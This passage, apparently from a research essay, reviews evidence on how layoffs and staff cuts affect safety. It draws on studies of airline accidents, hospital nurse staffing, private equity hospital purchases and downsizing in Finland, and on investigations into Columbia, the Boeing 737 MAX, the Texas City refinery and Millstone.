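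Of the financial studies, this one probably comes closest to the situation of a large technology company, which can be very profitable and still cut staff to satisfy investors. The study looked at injuries to the companies' own workers, which appeared in records that managers could check, but a neglected evaluation might do the company no harm that quarter or the next.

### Airline profits and accidents

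Airline accidents are hard to hide, and they mostly threaten customers, so they resemble the risk from an unsafe AI model more closely than factory injuries do. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accidents of 35 American airlines each year from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins the year before. The operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

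The estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. The same airline had more accidents after its bad years, which is hard to explain just by good managers achieving both high profits and safe flights. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. This may be because the regulator watched the largest airlines more closely and left them less freedom to economise on safety.

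Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. Small and medium-sized airlines reported more incidents after less profitable years. Large airlines reported more after more profitable years, which might mean that they had more incidents or that they were more willing to report them. The figures for international flights suggest that incident reports can be incomplete. Airlines that flew abroad more had more accidents, yet Rose's model implied that international flights had at most 5% as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights. Rose thought under-reporting was at least partly responsible, since the regulator had less information about what happened outside American airspace.

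Brigham Young University describes a later analysis by its researcher Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, which complicates the idea that poorer airlines are more dangerous. For every 10% by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Similarly, Caskey and Ozel found that the companies closest to their targets had the most injuries.

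Rose and Madsen covered different years and measured different things, so both could be right. An airline with thin profits may put off maintenance because it lacks money, while an airline just short of its target may do so because a small saving would close the gap. If Madsen is right, layoffs made to close a small gap before the end of the quarter may be more dangerous than deeper cuts at a company that has already given up on its target.

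## Staff cuts and workload in hospitals

Staff cuts can make work less safe even if nobody is afraid of losing their job. When fewer people have to do the same work, some of it doesn't get done, and a check that usually finds nothing is easy to skip.

Hospitals are the best place to study how staffing affects safety, because they record both how many nurses were on duty and which patients died, and deaths are hard to hide.

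### Patients per nurse and deaths after surgery

*Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) used a survey that asked 10,184 nurses at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals how many patients they had looked after on their last shift. The hospital averages ranged from four to eight patients per nurse. The researchers matched these averages with the records of 232,342 surgical patients from 1998 and 1999, of whom 2% died within 30 days of admission.

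Each extra patient per nurse went with 7% higher odds of death, after adjustment for the patients' health and the hospital's size, technology and teaching role. Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and when only 2% of patients die they are almost the same as the chance of dying. The increases multiply, so the difference between four patients per nurse and eight is

$$1.07^4 \approx 1.31,$$

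or 31% higher odds. Aiken and colleagues estimated that about five more of every 1,000 surgical patients would die if every hospital had eight patients per nurse instead of four.

Among patients who developed complications, the odds of death also rose by 7% for each extra patient per nurse. Heavy workloads therefore seem to make complications deadlier as well as more common, probably because nurses notice them later or have less time to respond.

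The study measured staffing only once, and Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that low staffing could be a consequence of poor results, for example if nurses leave badly run hospitals. A hospital short of nurses may also have worse equipment or less capable doctors. Before adjustment, the odds of death rose by 14% for each extra patient per nurse. Adjusting for recorded differences between patients and hospitals removed about half of this increase, and unrecorded differences might explain some of the rest.

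### Whether understaffed hospitals are just worse hospitals

In *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018) studied 138,133 patients on 32 wards of a large English hospital, comparing each ward's daily staffing with its own average. A patient's risk of death rose by 3% for each day, within the first five, that the ward had fewer registered nursing hours per patient than its average. Comparing each ward with itself removes the effect of constant faults, such as poor management.

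Short-staffed days could still be unusual in other ways, but patients were no sicker on admission when staffing was low, and accounting for weekends barely changed the results. Flu was slightly less common among patients who died after short-staffed days than among other patients who died.

*Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (2011), an earlier American study, found a 2% higher risk of death for each shift that fell at least eight nursing hours short of its target. The hospital's death rate was only 61% of what researchers expected for similar patients, and 84% of shifts came within eight hours of the target, so occasional understaffing seems to matter even where care is generally good.

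The largest of these studies, *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2024), analysed 626,313 admissions to four English hospital organisations. It found a 7.9% higher risk of death for each day of low registered-nurse staffing. A patient with two such days would face about a 16% higher risk by this estimate, compared with 6% by the 2018 estimate.

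Griffiths and colleagues estimated that filling a staffing gap with permanent registered nurses would cut the risk of death by 7.7%, compared with 4.1% for temporary ones. Temporary nurses may not know the ward, its patients or its routines. An employer that lays off experienced people and hires contractors when the workload grows may therefore restore the number of staff without fully restoring safety.

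Queensland, Australia, required 27 hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients on day shifts, and researchers compared them with 28 other hospitals. Workloads fell by nearly one patient per nurse in the hospitals under the policy and stayed the same in the others, according to the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2021). The chance of death fell by 7% for every patient removed from a nurse's workload, according to Medical Xpress' *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths & readmissions, shorter hospital stays, and savings* (2021), which matches the Pennsylvania estimate. The researchers estimated that the policy prevented 145 deaths.

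The two groups of hospitals may have been changing in other ways at the same time. Cutting nurses is also not the exact reverse of adding them, because the hospital may lose people who knew how things worked there.

Heavier workloads probably cause some deaths, though the number is uncertain. The comparisons between hospitals, between days on the same ward, and before and after a new rule have different weaknesses, but they all suggest this. Not every study finds an effect. *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals* (2023) reviewed 12 studies of registered nurses, and only seven linked more nurses to significantly lower mortality, usually with small effects. *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* (2016) calls the research on staffing and outcomes inconclusive.

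These studies all record how many nurses were working, not whether any had been laid off, and a ward can be short of nurses because somebody is ill or has resigned. Their results apply to a layoff only if it leaves more work for each person who stays. A hospital that lays off a fifth of its nurses and closes a fifth of its beds at the same time may not increase anyone's workload.

### Missed care

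Researchers use the term *missed care* for necessary tasks that nurses delay or leave undone. A nurse with eight patients has half as much time for each as a nurse with four, so she may postpone a round of observations even though nobody has decided that they don't matter. A patient's blood pressure may then fall for hours before anyone notices, and by then treatment may be too late.

Almost all the studies in a 2018 review, *The association between nurse staffing and omissions in nursing care*, found more missed care where there were fewer nurses. Nurses were more likely to miss planning and communication than clinical care, although many also missed essential procedures and monitoring. This is possibly because a patient in pain needs attention at once, while a handover that is too short may go unnoticed. If so, short-staffed nurses may first drop the work that helps colleagues catch problems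 later.

Missed care is also associated with harm to patients. *What impact does nursing care left undone have on patient outcomes?* reviewed 14 studies, seven of which linked missed care to harms such as medication errors, infections and falls. In *Rationing of Nursing Care and Its Relationship with Nurse Staffing*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2019) used surveys of 7,802 nurses and 5,430 patients to test a model in which staffing affects missed care, which in turn affects patients. The data fitted the model, and nurses on units with fewer nurses per patient reported leaving more care undone.

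This evidence is weaker than the evidence on deaths. Every study in the 2018 review used subjective measures of missed care, mostly nurses' own recollections. Exhausted nurses may remember a bad shift as worse than it was, or may not admit what they left out, just as nurses on some wards are reluctant to report errors. A model like Zhu's can also fit the data well even if it has the order of causes wrong. Missed care is still the most plausible link between staffing and deaths, partly because it explains why patients with complications die more often when nurses have more patients.

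### Hospitals that restructure or change owners

In the 1990s, nurses across the United States told researchers that hospital staffing was too low for safe care. The Pennsylvania study dates from the end of that decade, but it measured staffing only once, so it can't show whether patients fared worse after a particular hospital cut its staff. Researchers can make a before-and-after comparison when a hospital changes owners.

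Private equity firms buy companies with money from investors and lenders, usually to sell them within several years. A hospital they buy typically takes on the debt, and cutting staff is a common way to produce a return. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes*, compared 51 American hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 similar hospitals that were not, from three years before the purchase to three years after. The patients all had Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

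Preventable adverse events rose by 25.4% compared with the other hospitals, or by 4.6 per 10,000 hospital stays. Falls rose by 27.3%. Infections from central lines, which are tubes inserted into large veins, rose by 37.7% even though the hospitals inserted 16.2% fewer lines. Together, those figures imply that the risk per line rose by roughly 64%. More thorough record-keeping for billing probably doesn't explain the increases, because hospitals can't charge Medicare more for these events and may lose money if they have too many.

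Deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital did not change relative to the comparison group. After the purchase, the hospitals treated slightly younger patients and transferred more of them to other hospitals, so care could have declined somewhat without raising the death rate. Kannan and colleagues suggest that staff cuts explain the additional falls and infections, but they did not measure staffing.

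A 2025 study by Kannan and colleagues, described in Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity Firms*, compared 49 hospitals acquired by private equity firms with 293 others. After the purchase, the acquired hospitals cut their full-time employees by an average of 11.6% relative to the others, and their spending on emergency department salaries by 18%. Their emergency department deaths rose by seven per 10,000 visits, a 13% increase from the earlier rate of 52.

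The results for intensive care complicate this explanation. Salary spending there fell by 16%, nearly as much as in emergency departments, yet Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports no significant difference in deaths. Intensive care stays became shorter and transfers to other hospitals increased, so some of the sickest patients may have died elsewhere. New owners also change more than the number of staff. The debt alone could matter, since Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries to workers at companies whose debt had risen.

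Other research suggests that it matters whose jobs are cut. Gao, Sevilir and Kim (2023), in *Private Equity in the Hospital Industry*, found that employment fell by 6% in the four years after a private equity purchase. The number of administrators fell by 17% and stayed low. The number of nurses, pharmacists and physicians also fell but later returned to its earlier level. Deaths and readmissions among patients with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia did not rise.

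Private equity firms may choose hospitals that were about to change anyway, so Gao and colleagues looked at states that relaxed their limits on business ownership of medical practices, which made private equity purchases more likely. Hospitals in those states cut administrators by more than 9% and hardly changed their medical staff. This supports the idea that the new owners decided where to cut.

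Gao and colleagues' findings are consistent with the increase in falls and infections, because a hospital can have more of both without a measurable rise in deaths from three particular illnesses. But the findings conflict with the idea that any staff cut endangers patients. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (2022) found that the death rate for heart attack patients was 1.4 percentage points lower after private equity purchases, with no clear difference for four other conditions. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the acquired hospitals were admitting healthier patients.

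Cutting administrators may still have drawbacks. Gao and colleagues found that patients became less satisfied, although the same happened at hospitals that other for-profit companies bought. Patients' experience of care kept worsening each year after a private equity purchase, according to *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025) from BIDMC, a Boston hospital. If other effects also accumulate, a study that follows hospitals for three years will miss some of them.

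These studies of ownership are more relevant to layoffs than the studies of nurses' workloads, because two of them record a lasting reduction in staff. But they count the people who remain and don't separate layoffs from resignations and unfilled posts.

### Illness among the survivors

Downsizing may reduce capacity further if the extra work makes the remaining staff ill. The best evidence comes from Finland, where unemployment rose from 3% in 1990 to 16% in 1993 and towns had to save money. The law did not let them cut services to match, so the remaining staff had to do the same work with fewer colleagues.

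Kivimäki, Vahtera and colleagues (2000), in *Factors underlying the effect of organisational downsizing on health of employees*, followed 764 employees of the town of Raisio, including nurses, doctors, teachers and cleaners, from before the cuts until after them. Where the days worked in an occupation had fallen by more than 18%, survivors had 2.17 times as many medically certified sickness absences as where they had fallen by less than 8%. Changes in the work itself statistically accounted for about half of this difference. The researchers also adjusted for each change separately:

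| Change at work | Reduction in the absence ratio after adjusting for it |
|---|---|
| Greater physical demands | 28% |
| Less say in decisions | 19% |
| Less use of skills | 12% |
| Greater job insecurity | 8% |

Heavier work explained more of the absence than insecurity did, which suggests that removing the fear of layoffs would leave most of the strain in place. But the town cut staff through retirements and unfilled posts, and only people without permanent contracts lost their jobs, so fear might matter more in a company that lays off permanent staff. Physical demands are also less relevant to desk work, although the overall results were similar for employees with high and low incomes.

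A larger study, *Organisational downsizing, sickness absence, and mortality* (Vahtera, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2004), followed 22,430 people who kept their jobs in four Finnish towns. After cuts of more than 18%, the remaining staff were twice as likely to die of cardiovascular disease as those in occupations with little or no downsizing. The estimate rests on only 79 cardiovascular deaths, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 3.9, so the true increase could be very small or very large. Most of the excess deaths came in the first few years. Deaths from other causes did not increase, which makes it less likely that people who stayed after large cuts were poorer or less healthy to begin with.

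Permanent employees who had been through large cuts also had about 18 more absences a year per 100 people. Temporary employees showed no such increase. Vahtera and colleagues suggest that those with the least secure jobs came to work while ill. If so, a full roster after a layoff may include people too ill to work carefully.

The strain may not last. *Association of company downsizing with the risk of mental distress among employees* (2025) cites one review in which the harm to mental health seemed to come mainly from the initial shock, but another in which most studies found a lasting decline in well-being. Even a short period of extra absence can be dangerous if it comes just after a cut. On a hypothetical ward with 30 patients and six nurses, each nurse has five patients. Cutting one post raises that to six, and if another nurse then falls ill, the remaining four have 7.5 each. If the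 Pennsylvania relationship is causal and holds for a single ward, the odds of death would be 7% higher than before the cut with five nurses and 18% higher with four.

Overworked staff may also resign. In Pennsylvania, 43% of nurses who were both burned out and dissatisfied intended to leave within a year, compared with 11% of those who were neither. *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* (2024) links departures to patient deaths in English hospitals. An increase of one standard deviation in monthly nurse turnover was associated with about five more deaths per 10,000 emergency patients, and an equivalent increase in senior doctor turnover with about two more.

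## Staff cuts and independent checking in aviation, spaceflight and refining

Some staff cuts remove the people whose job is to find other people's mistakes. A shortage of nurses may harm patients within days, but a company that loses an inspector may notice nothing for years, because most of the work she would have checked was sound. Rose's figures on airline profits and accidents can't show which check an airline dropped, but official investigations of disasters often can.

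### What an accident investigation can show

Investigators can read internal memos, interview the people involved and follow a decision from a budget meeting to a broken part. But they investigate only companies that had a disaster. If 100 companies halved their inspection staff and two had a disaster in the next ten years, investigators would visit those two and find the cuts. If another 100 companies kept all their inspectors and also had two disasters, the cuts would have made no difference to the disaster rate, but investigators would miss this because they would not have examined the companies without disasters.

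Hindsight adds to the problem. Somebody in most large organisations has probably written a memo predicting disaster, but people remember it only if an accident makes it look prophetic.

Investigators also decide how far back to look. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) criticises investigations that stop at "the line worker who forgot to insert the bolt". The board traced the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to the end of the Cold War, which had weakened political support for NASA's budget. Investigators find more causes as they look further back, and it becomes harder to say what would have happened without any one of them.

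### NASA's shrinking second check

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. Over the previous decade, the shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA had saved money mainly by shrinking the workforce.

| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
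|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

NASA shrank its own staff through buyouts, early retirement and unfilled posts, so fear of layoffs may have mattered less there than lost capacity. It also froze hiring for most of the 1990s, which left few younger people to learn from those leaving. By early 2000, NASA's leaders accepted that the cuts had gone too far. Studies had described "serious skill imbalances and an overtaxed core workforce", and the agency planned to hire several hundred people.

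In 1996 NASA gave most shuttle operations, including many safety inspections, to United Space Alliance, a company set up by two of its contractors. The contract let the company keep 35% of any savings, but it had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees. Until then, a government team and a contractor team had checked each other's work at Kennedy Space Center, NASA's launch site. José Garcia, a senior engineer there, wrote to President Clinton in 1995 that removing this double check was the biggest threat to crews since the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. He wrote that anyone without a hidden agenda or a "fear of losing his job" would admit that it affected safety.

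Some simple arithmetic supports Garcia's concern. The chance that a fault gets past two inspectors is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first did}).$$

The value of a second check depends heavily on who does it. If two inspectors each miss 10% of faults, and they miss them independently, only 1% get past both. Removing one inspector raises that to 10%. But if the second inspector trusts the first, or answers to the same manager, she may overlook 80% of the faults the first one missed. Then 8% get through, almost as many as with one inspector.

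NASA reduced its own checks more than the contractors reduced theirs. At Marshall Space Flight Center, government inspection points fell 72%, from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002, while contractor inspections fell 44%. Kennedy Space Center cut its government inspections by more than 80%. A request there for a final review of the main engines before installation was repeatedly refused because there weren't enough staff.

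The inspections that remained found few faults. In two and a half years, Kennedy's inspectors recorded 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections, or about one in 7,000. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) calls this rate statistically improbable, and technicians and inspectors doubted it too. Managers had discouraged inspectors from formally rejecting work and told them to help the contractor fix it instead, which left no record of the fault. A low rejection rate, like a low injury count, could therefore reflect either good work or under-reporting.

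The board found strong industrial safety programmes protecting workers everywhere it looked, and employees at one depot had gone more than 750 days without losing work time to an accident. So an organisation can protect its own staff well while its checks on the product get worse.

The board considered the faults in NASA's quality assurance, including the missing inspections, unrelated to the loss of Columbia, but said they might contribute to a future accident. Its broader criticism of the cuts was that staff reductions and outsourcing had removed experienced people who could challenge the programme's managers. After the foam hit, engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but the managers had already decided that it was a maintenance problem, and nobody with enough authority challenged them.

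This explanation is plausible but hard to test. NASA had tolerated foam strikes for 22 years, starting long before the cuts of the 1990s, so a larger safety staff might have accepted the strike on Columbia too. The investigation provides strong evidence that the cuts weakened NASA's checks, but weaker evidence that Columbia would have survived without the cuts.

### Checkers who depend on the people they check

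NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. A programme "bought" safety services from them, so a safety manager who objected too often might have had less work the following year. According to the chapter on organisational causes in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), government auditors had warned about this arrangement in 1990, and it was still in place on Columbia's final flight.

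At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety. Before each launch, he organised a safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme's manager, so he had to assess his own work. Adding staff would not have solved that problem. NASA also had a confidential reporting system for its own staff, similar to the one it runs for airline pilots, but the board still found that staff struggled to get dissenting opinions to the top.

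The board compared NASA with organisations that separate safety decisions from budgets and schedules. In the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, the people who set technical requirements don't answer to the managers responsible for cost. The programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company that checks rockets for the US Air Force, had its own laboratories and no launch schedule to meet. The launches it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

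Independent checking may explain only part of the fivefold difference. The Air Force may have used more proven rockets or spent more on each launch. The board also picked these organisations because they were successful, which is the opposite of the selection problem with accidents. It may have left out organisations that had equally independent checkers and still failed.

The Navy also worked harder to keep its knowledge. The director of its nuclear programme served for at least eight years, and the programme recorded the reason for every technical requirement. At NASA, the 1996 contract led experienced engineers to change jobs, and less experienced ones took over monitoring the contractor. If nobody wrote down why a part must stay below a certain temperature, a newcomer can't easily tell whether slightly exceeding that limit is harmless, and the person who knew may have left with a buyout.

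### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to certify on its behalf that aircraft meet safety rules. Boeing pays these certifiers, but their job may require them to rule against the company.

This arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report blamed production pressure, faulty design assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest among the certifiers and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The production pressure came from competition with a new Airbus model, not from the threat of layoffs.

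In 2016 some certifiers raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reports, and Boeing didn't change the design enough. Telling the FAA might not have helped. The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). A certifier who had heard of such cases could reasonably conclude that speaking up was risky and useless.

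Congress then ordered an expert review of how Boeing manages this work. The panel held more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and published its conclusions in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Boeing had changed how its certifiers were managed, which left fewer opportunities for interference. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions on pay and "furlough ranking", presumably the order in which employees lose work when the company needs fewer of them.

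That ranking connects job cuts with independent checking. A certifier who refuses to approve an aircraft may wonder whether her refusal has made her more likely to be laid off. The panel found that managers had the opportunity to retaliate, but it doesn't say how often they did. Some certifiers did tell the panel that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them, according to CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024). The unit was also losing key experience as people left or retired.

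The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024. A month later, Boeing announced that it would cut about 17,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. The company-wide figure doesn't show how many of those jobs belonged to certifiers or inspectors.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for safety violations at Boeing. It found, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifier to approve a 737 MAX so the company could deliver it on time, although the certifier had decided the aircraft didn't meet the standards. The violations dated from September 2023 to February 2024, so the later job cuts can't have caused them. But they show that pressure on certifiers continued after the reforms that followed the crashes.

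### Budget cuts at Texas City

The Texas City case is more about lost staff capacity than lost independent checking, and the two sides dispute how much the cuts mattered. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery there killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting part of the plant had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and caught fire. One control-room operator was responsible for three units at the time.

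After merging with Amoco in the late 1990s, BP ordered its refineries to cut fixed spending by 25%, although much of the equipment at its Texas City refinery was in disrepair. In late 2004, managers set a "challenge" to cut a further 25% the next year. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the cuts left the refinery with fewer operators and trainers, a smaller training budget and less reliable equipment, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. The board concluded that years of cost-cutting had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe".

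BP disagreed, and its own investigation did not identify budget decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. But Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* reports that the company accepted that the accident was preventable and said its findings were generally consistent with the board's. So the dispute was mostly about how far back to trace the causes. BP faced legal claims over the explosion, which gave it a reason to stop at mistakes made inside the refinery.

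The board's case is hard to prove if a root cause means something without which the explosion would not have happened. Operators at a better-funded refinery might also have overfilled the tower, and because the second round of cuts came only months before the explosion, some of it may not have taken effect. But there is good evidence for the weaker claim that the cuts made the refinery vulnerable. Restarting a unit is rare and dangerous, a well-trained operator with time to watch the instruments is an important safeguard, and the cuts affected both training and the number of operators.

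The uniform 25% target made this worse because it required the same percentage cut from a department that was already struggling as from one with staff to spare.

### Layoffs and retaliation at Millstone

Northeast Utilities shut down all three reactors at its Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut in late 1995 and early 1996 because of design and operating problems. In January 1996, the company laid off 102 people and completed an internal study that found its programme for handling employees' safety concerns ineffective. One of the study's findings, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission order *EA-96-439* (1996), was that managers tended to punish people who raised concerns.

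Three of the people laid off said that the company had chosen them because they had spoken up. A team that the NRC appointed later examined their case along with two earlier ones, and gave its conclusions in the NRC's *Report of Review, Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999):

| Year | What the company did | The team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Demoted two supervisors during a reorganisation | Enough evidence of retaliation |
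| 1995 | Dismissed an engineering supervisor who had reported a threat from his boss | Enough evidence of retaliation |
| 1996 | Laid off three employees as part of a cut of 102 | Not enough evidence of retaliation |

In 1993 managers met and filled the supervisors' posts, looking for the "best fit" without performance appraisals in front of them. Apparently nobody considered the two supervisors, although both had strong appraisals. Days before the company announced the reorganisation, both had raised controversial safety issues with the vice president who ran it.

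The 1996 layoff was more formal. Managers scored employees against their colleagues, using each employee's last two appraisals and predicted performance. The company then checked the scores of certain people who had raised safety concerns, to make sure nobody had singled them out. Colleagues confirmed that there were real problems with the three employees' work.

This doesn't clear the company. It had destroyed the scores of the employees it kept, so the review team couldn't compare them with the scores of the three it laid off. NRC staff first concluded that retaliation was probable, then reversed themselves (NRC, *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered*, 1999). Still, the contrast suggests that an informal restructuring can threaten critics more than a large layoff with written criteria.

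The fear at Millstone predated the layoffs, as the company's own reviews had found similar problems since 1991. Separate investigations by the owner, a contractor and the NRC found that safety problems had built up because workers feared retaliation if they reported them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017). The NRC imposed a $2.1 million fine, a record at the time. The repairs and the lost income from the closed reactors nearly bankrupted the owner.

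The NRC required the company to hire an independent overseer for its handling of safety concerns before any reactor could restart. The overseer sent its reports to the regulator and the company at the same time, so managers couldn't soften them first. The NRC ended the requirement in March 1999, after its own staff, the overseer and representatives of an employees' group had reported favourably on the changes. This is modest evidence that outside supervision can repair a workplace where people are afraid to speak up, though the threat of keeping the reactors shut probably helped.

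### Treating a staffing change as a safety change

Engineers at hazardous plants usually have to assess a new valve or chemical before they introduce it, and the same rule can apply to cutting a job. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on the federal workplace safety agency to make refineries and chemical plants assess the safety effects of mergers, reorganisations, downsizing and budget cuts.

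Britain already had such a rule for nuclear sites. Licence Condition 36 requires operators to control any change to their organisation or resources that may affect safety. They must grade each proposed change by its importance to safety and justify it in writing, and the regulator can order them to halt it. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety more generally, published similar guidance for other hazardous industries in 2003.

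Before anyone proposes a cut, the operator lists the tasks that keep the site safe and how many people, with what skills, it needs to do them. The list should include informal work that job descriptions may not mention, such as being the engineer everybody calls when a reading looks strange.

Managers then describe the change they want and grade it by the harm that poor planning or execution could cause. Halving the number of inspectors would need far more study than closing a canteen.

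In the next and most laborious step, managers trace each task from the person who does it now to the person who will take it over. They check whether the new person has the time, training and authority to do it, including in an emergency or when a colleague is ill. At NASA in 1996, managers would have had to ask who would make the second check after the government inspector had gone, and whether that person could refuse to let a shuttle fly. If nobody can take over a task, managers have to show that it is unnecessary or keep the post.

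They also assess the transition separately from the final arrangement, because moving to a sound new structure can still be dangerous. Employees may leave early once they hear about the cuts, or the company may let an expert go before her successor is ready.

Someone who won't gain from the savings should then review the case. Managers make the change in stages and watch for signs of trouble, such as overdue maintenance or rising overtime. If they decide beforehand how much overtime would make them stop, they will find it harder to explain away bad results.

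There is little evidence that the rule prevents accidents. No controlled study seems to have compared similar sites with and without it, and major nuclear accidents are too rare for Britain's record to settle the question. The case for the rule rests mainly on the investigations, which show the kinds of loss that a good assessment should catch.

NASA's experience shows how assessments of cuts can fail. An outside review in 1994 found that the first cuts had not significantly affected the shuttle programme's basic capabilities. NASA's own review then concluded that another 5,900 people could be cut without compromising safety. In 1995 an advisory committee called the shuttle "mature and reliable" and recommended reducing the safety organisation. NASA's independent safety panel accused the committee of complacency, but the next year the panel itself found that streamlining had not created unacceptable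 risks.

Each of these reviewers may have been right about the cut they assessed. The total number of people working on the shuttle fell by 42% between 1993 and 2002, but by more than 9% in only one of those years. A company that assesses each cut against last year's staffing can approve all of them and still end up with too few people, so it needs to compare every proposal with the original list of tasks.

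An assessment of tasks also won't show whether a manager is using a layoff to get rid of a critic. To detect that, a company needs something like Millstone's extra check on people who had raised concerns, and the Millstone review team recommended keeping the records of everyone considered for a cut. Both measures are easy to adopt, but giving a reviewer the power to refuse a cut is harder. In 1996, the head of the shuttle programme at NASA headquarters argued that moving the programme's management to Johnson Space Center would make it less safe. NASA's administrator heard him out several times but went ahead, and the programme head resigned.

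## Layoffs among engineers and the case of Meta in 2026

An engineer's mistakes, like an aircraft inspector's, mostly harm people outside the company, who have no way of knowing who checked the product. Layoffs among engineers have been studied much less than staffing among nurses. The evidence consists of one careful study of a technology company that cut staff, a handful of studies of faulty products, and a detailed news account of the 2026 layoffs at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models.

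### A technology company before, during and after downsizing

In January 1993, Teresa Amabile and Regina Conti surveyed employees of an American electronics company with more than 30,000 staff, as part of an earlier project. About four months later, the chairman announced that the company would cut 12–15% of its workforce through early retirement, buyouts and layoffs. The researchers therefore had measurements from before the announcement, which studies of downsizing usually lack. They repeated the survey partway through the cuts, as the cuts ended, and five months later, and published the results in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999). A total of 754 people took part. Each survey went to a new random sample because the company insisted on anonymous answers.

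Employees rated how well various statements described their workplace, on a scale from 1 (never or almost never true) to 4 (always or almost always true):

| Average rating | January 1993 | July 1994 | December 1994 | May 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of the work | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Support within the work group | 3.07 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 2.92 |
| Encouragement from the organisation | 2.58 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
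| Workload pressure | 2.59 | 2.61 | 2.55 | 2.37 |

Creativity fell by more than half a standard deviation and had recovered only half of that loss five months after the cuts ended. Productivity also fell but had almost recovered by then. In the laboratory experiment by Probst and colleagues, students threatened with layoffs also became less creative, but their productivity rose. The researchers expected such gains to fade if the stress continued, according to Personnel Today.

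Support within the work group matters most for safety, because it covers whether colleagues trust each other, communicate well and challenge each other's ideas constructively. Engineers who stop challenging each other will miss more mistakes. Workload pressure hardly changed during the cuts and then fell, so overwork doesn't explain the decline. In the Finnish towns, by contrast, heavier work accounted for much of the survivors' extra sick leave.

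The company's own records give some support to the survey. Between the year the downsizing started and the year it ended, headcount fell by 15% and the number of inventions employees submitted fell by 24%, or about 11% per person. Patent applications fell only in line with headcount, but applications take so long to prepare that many probably came from earlier work. Amabile and Conti could get figures for only two years, so this evidence is weak.

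Creativity was lower among people who expected more cuts in their own department and among those who had lost familiar colleagues. The size of a department's past cuts made no clear difference. One employee said that people "don't take risks because of the ramifications". Together, the three measures of downsizing explained only 4% of the variation in creativity. Still, the findings suggest that a company does less damage if it finishes its cuts quickly and then promises a period without any more, as Amabile and Conti recommend.

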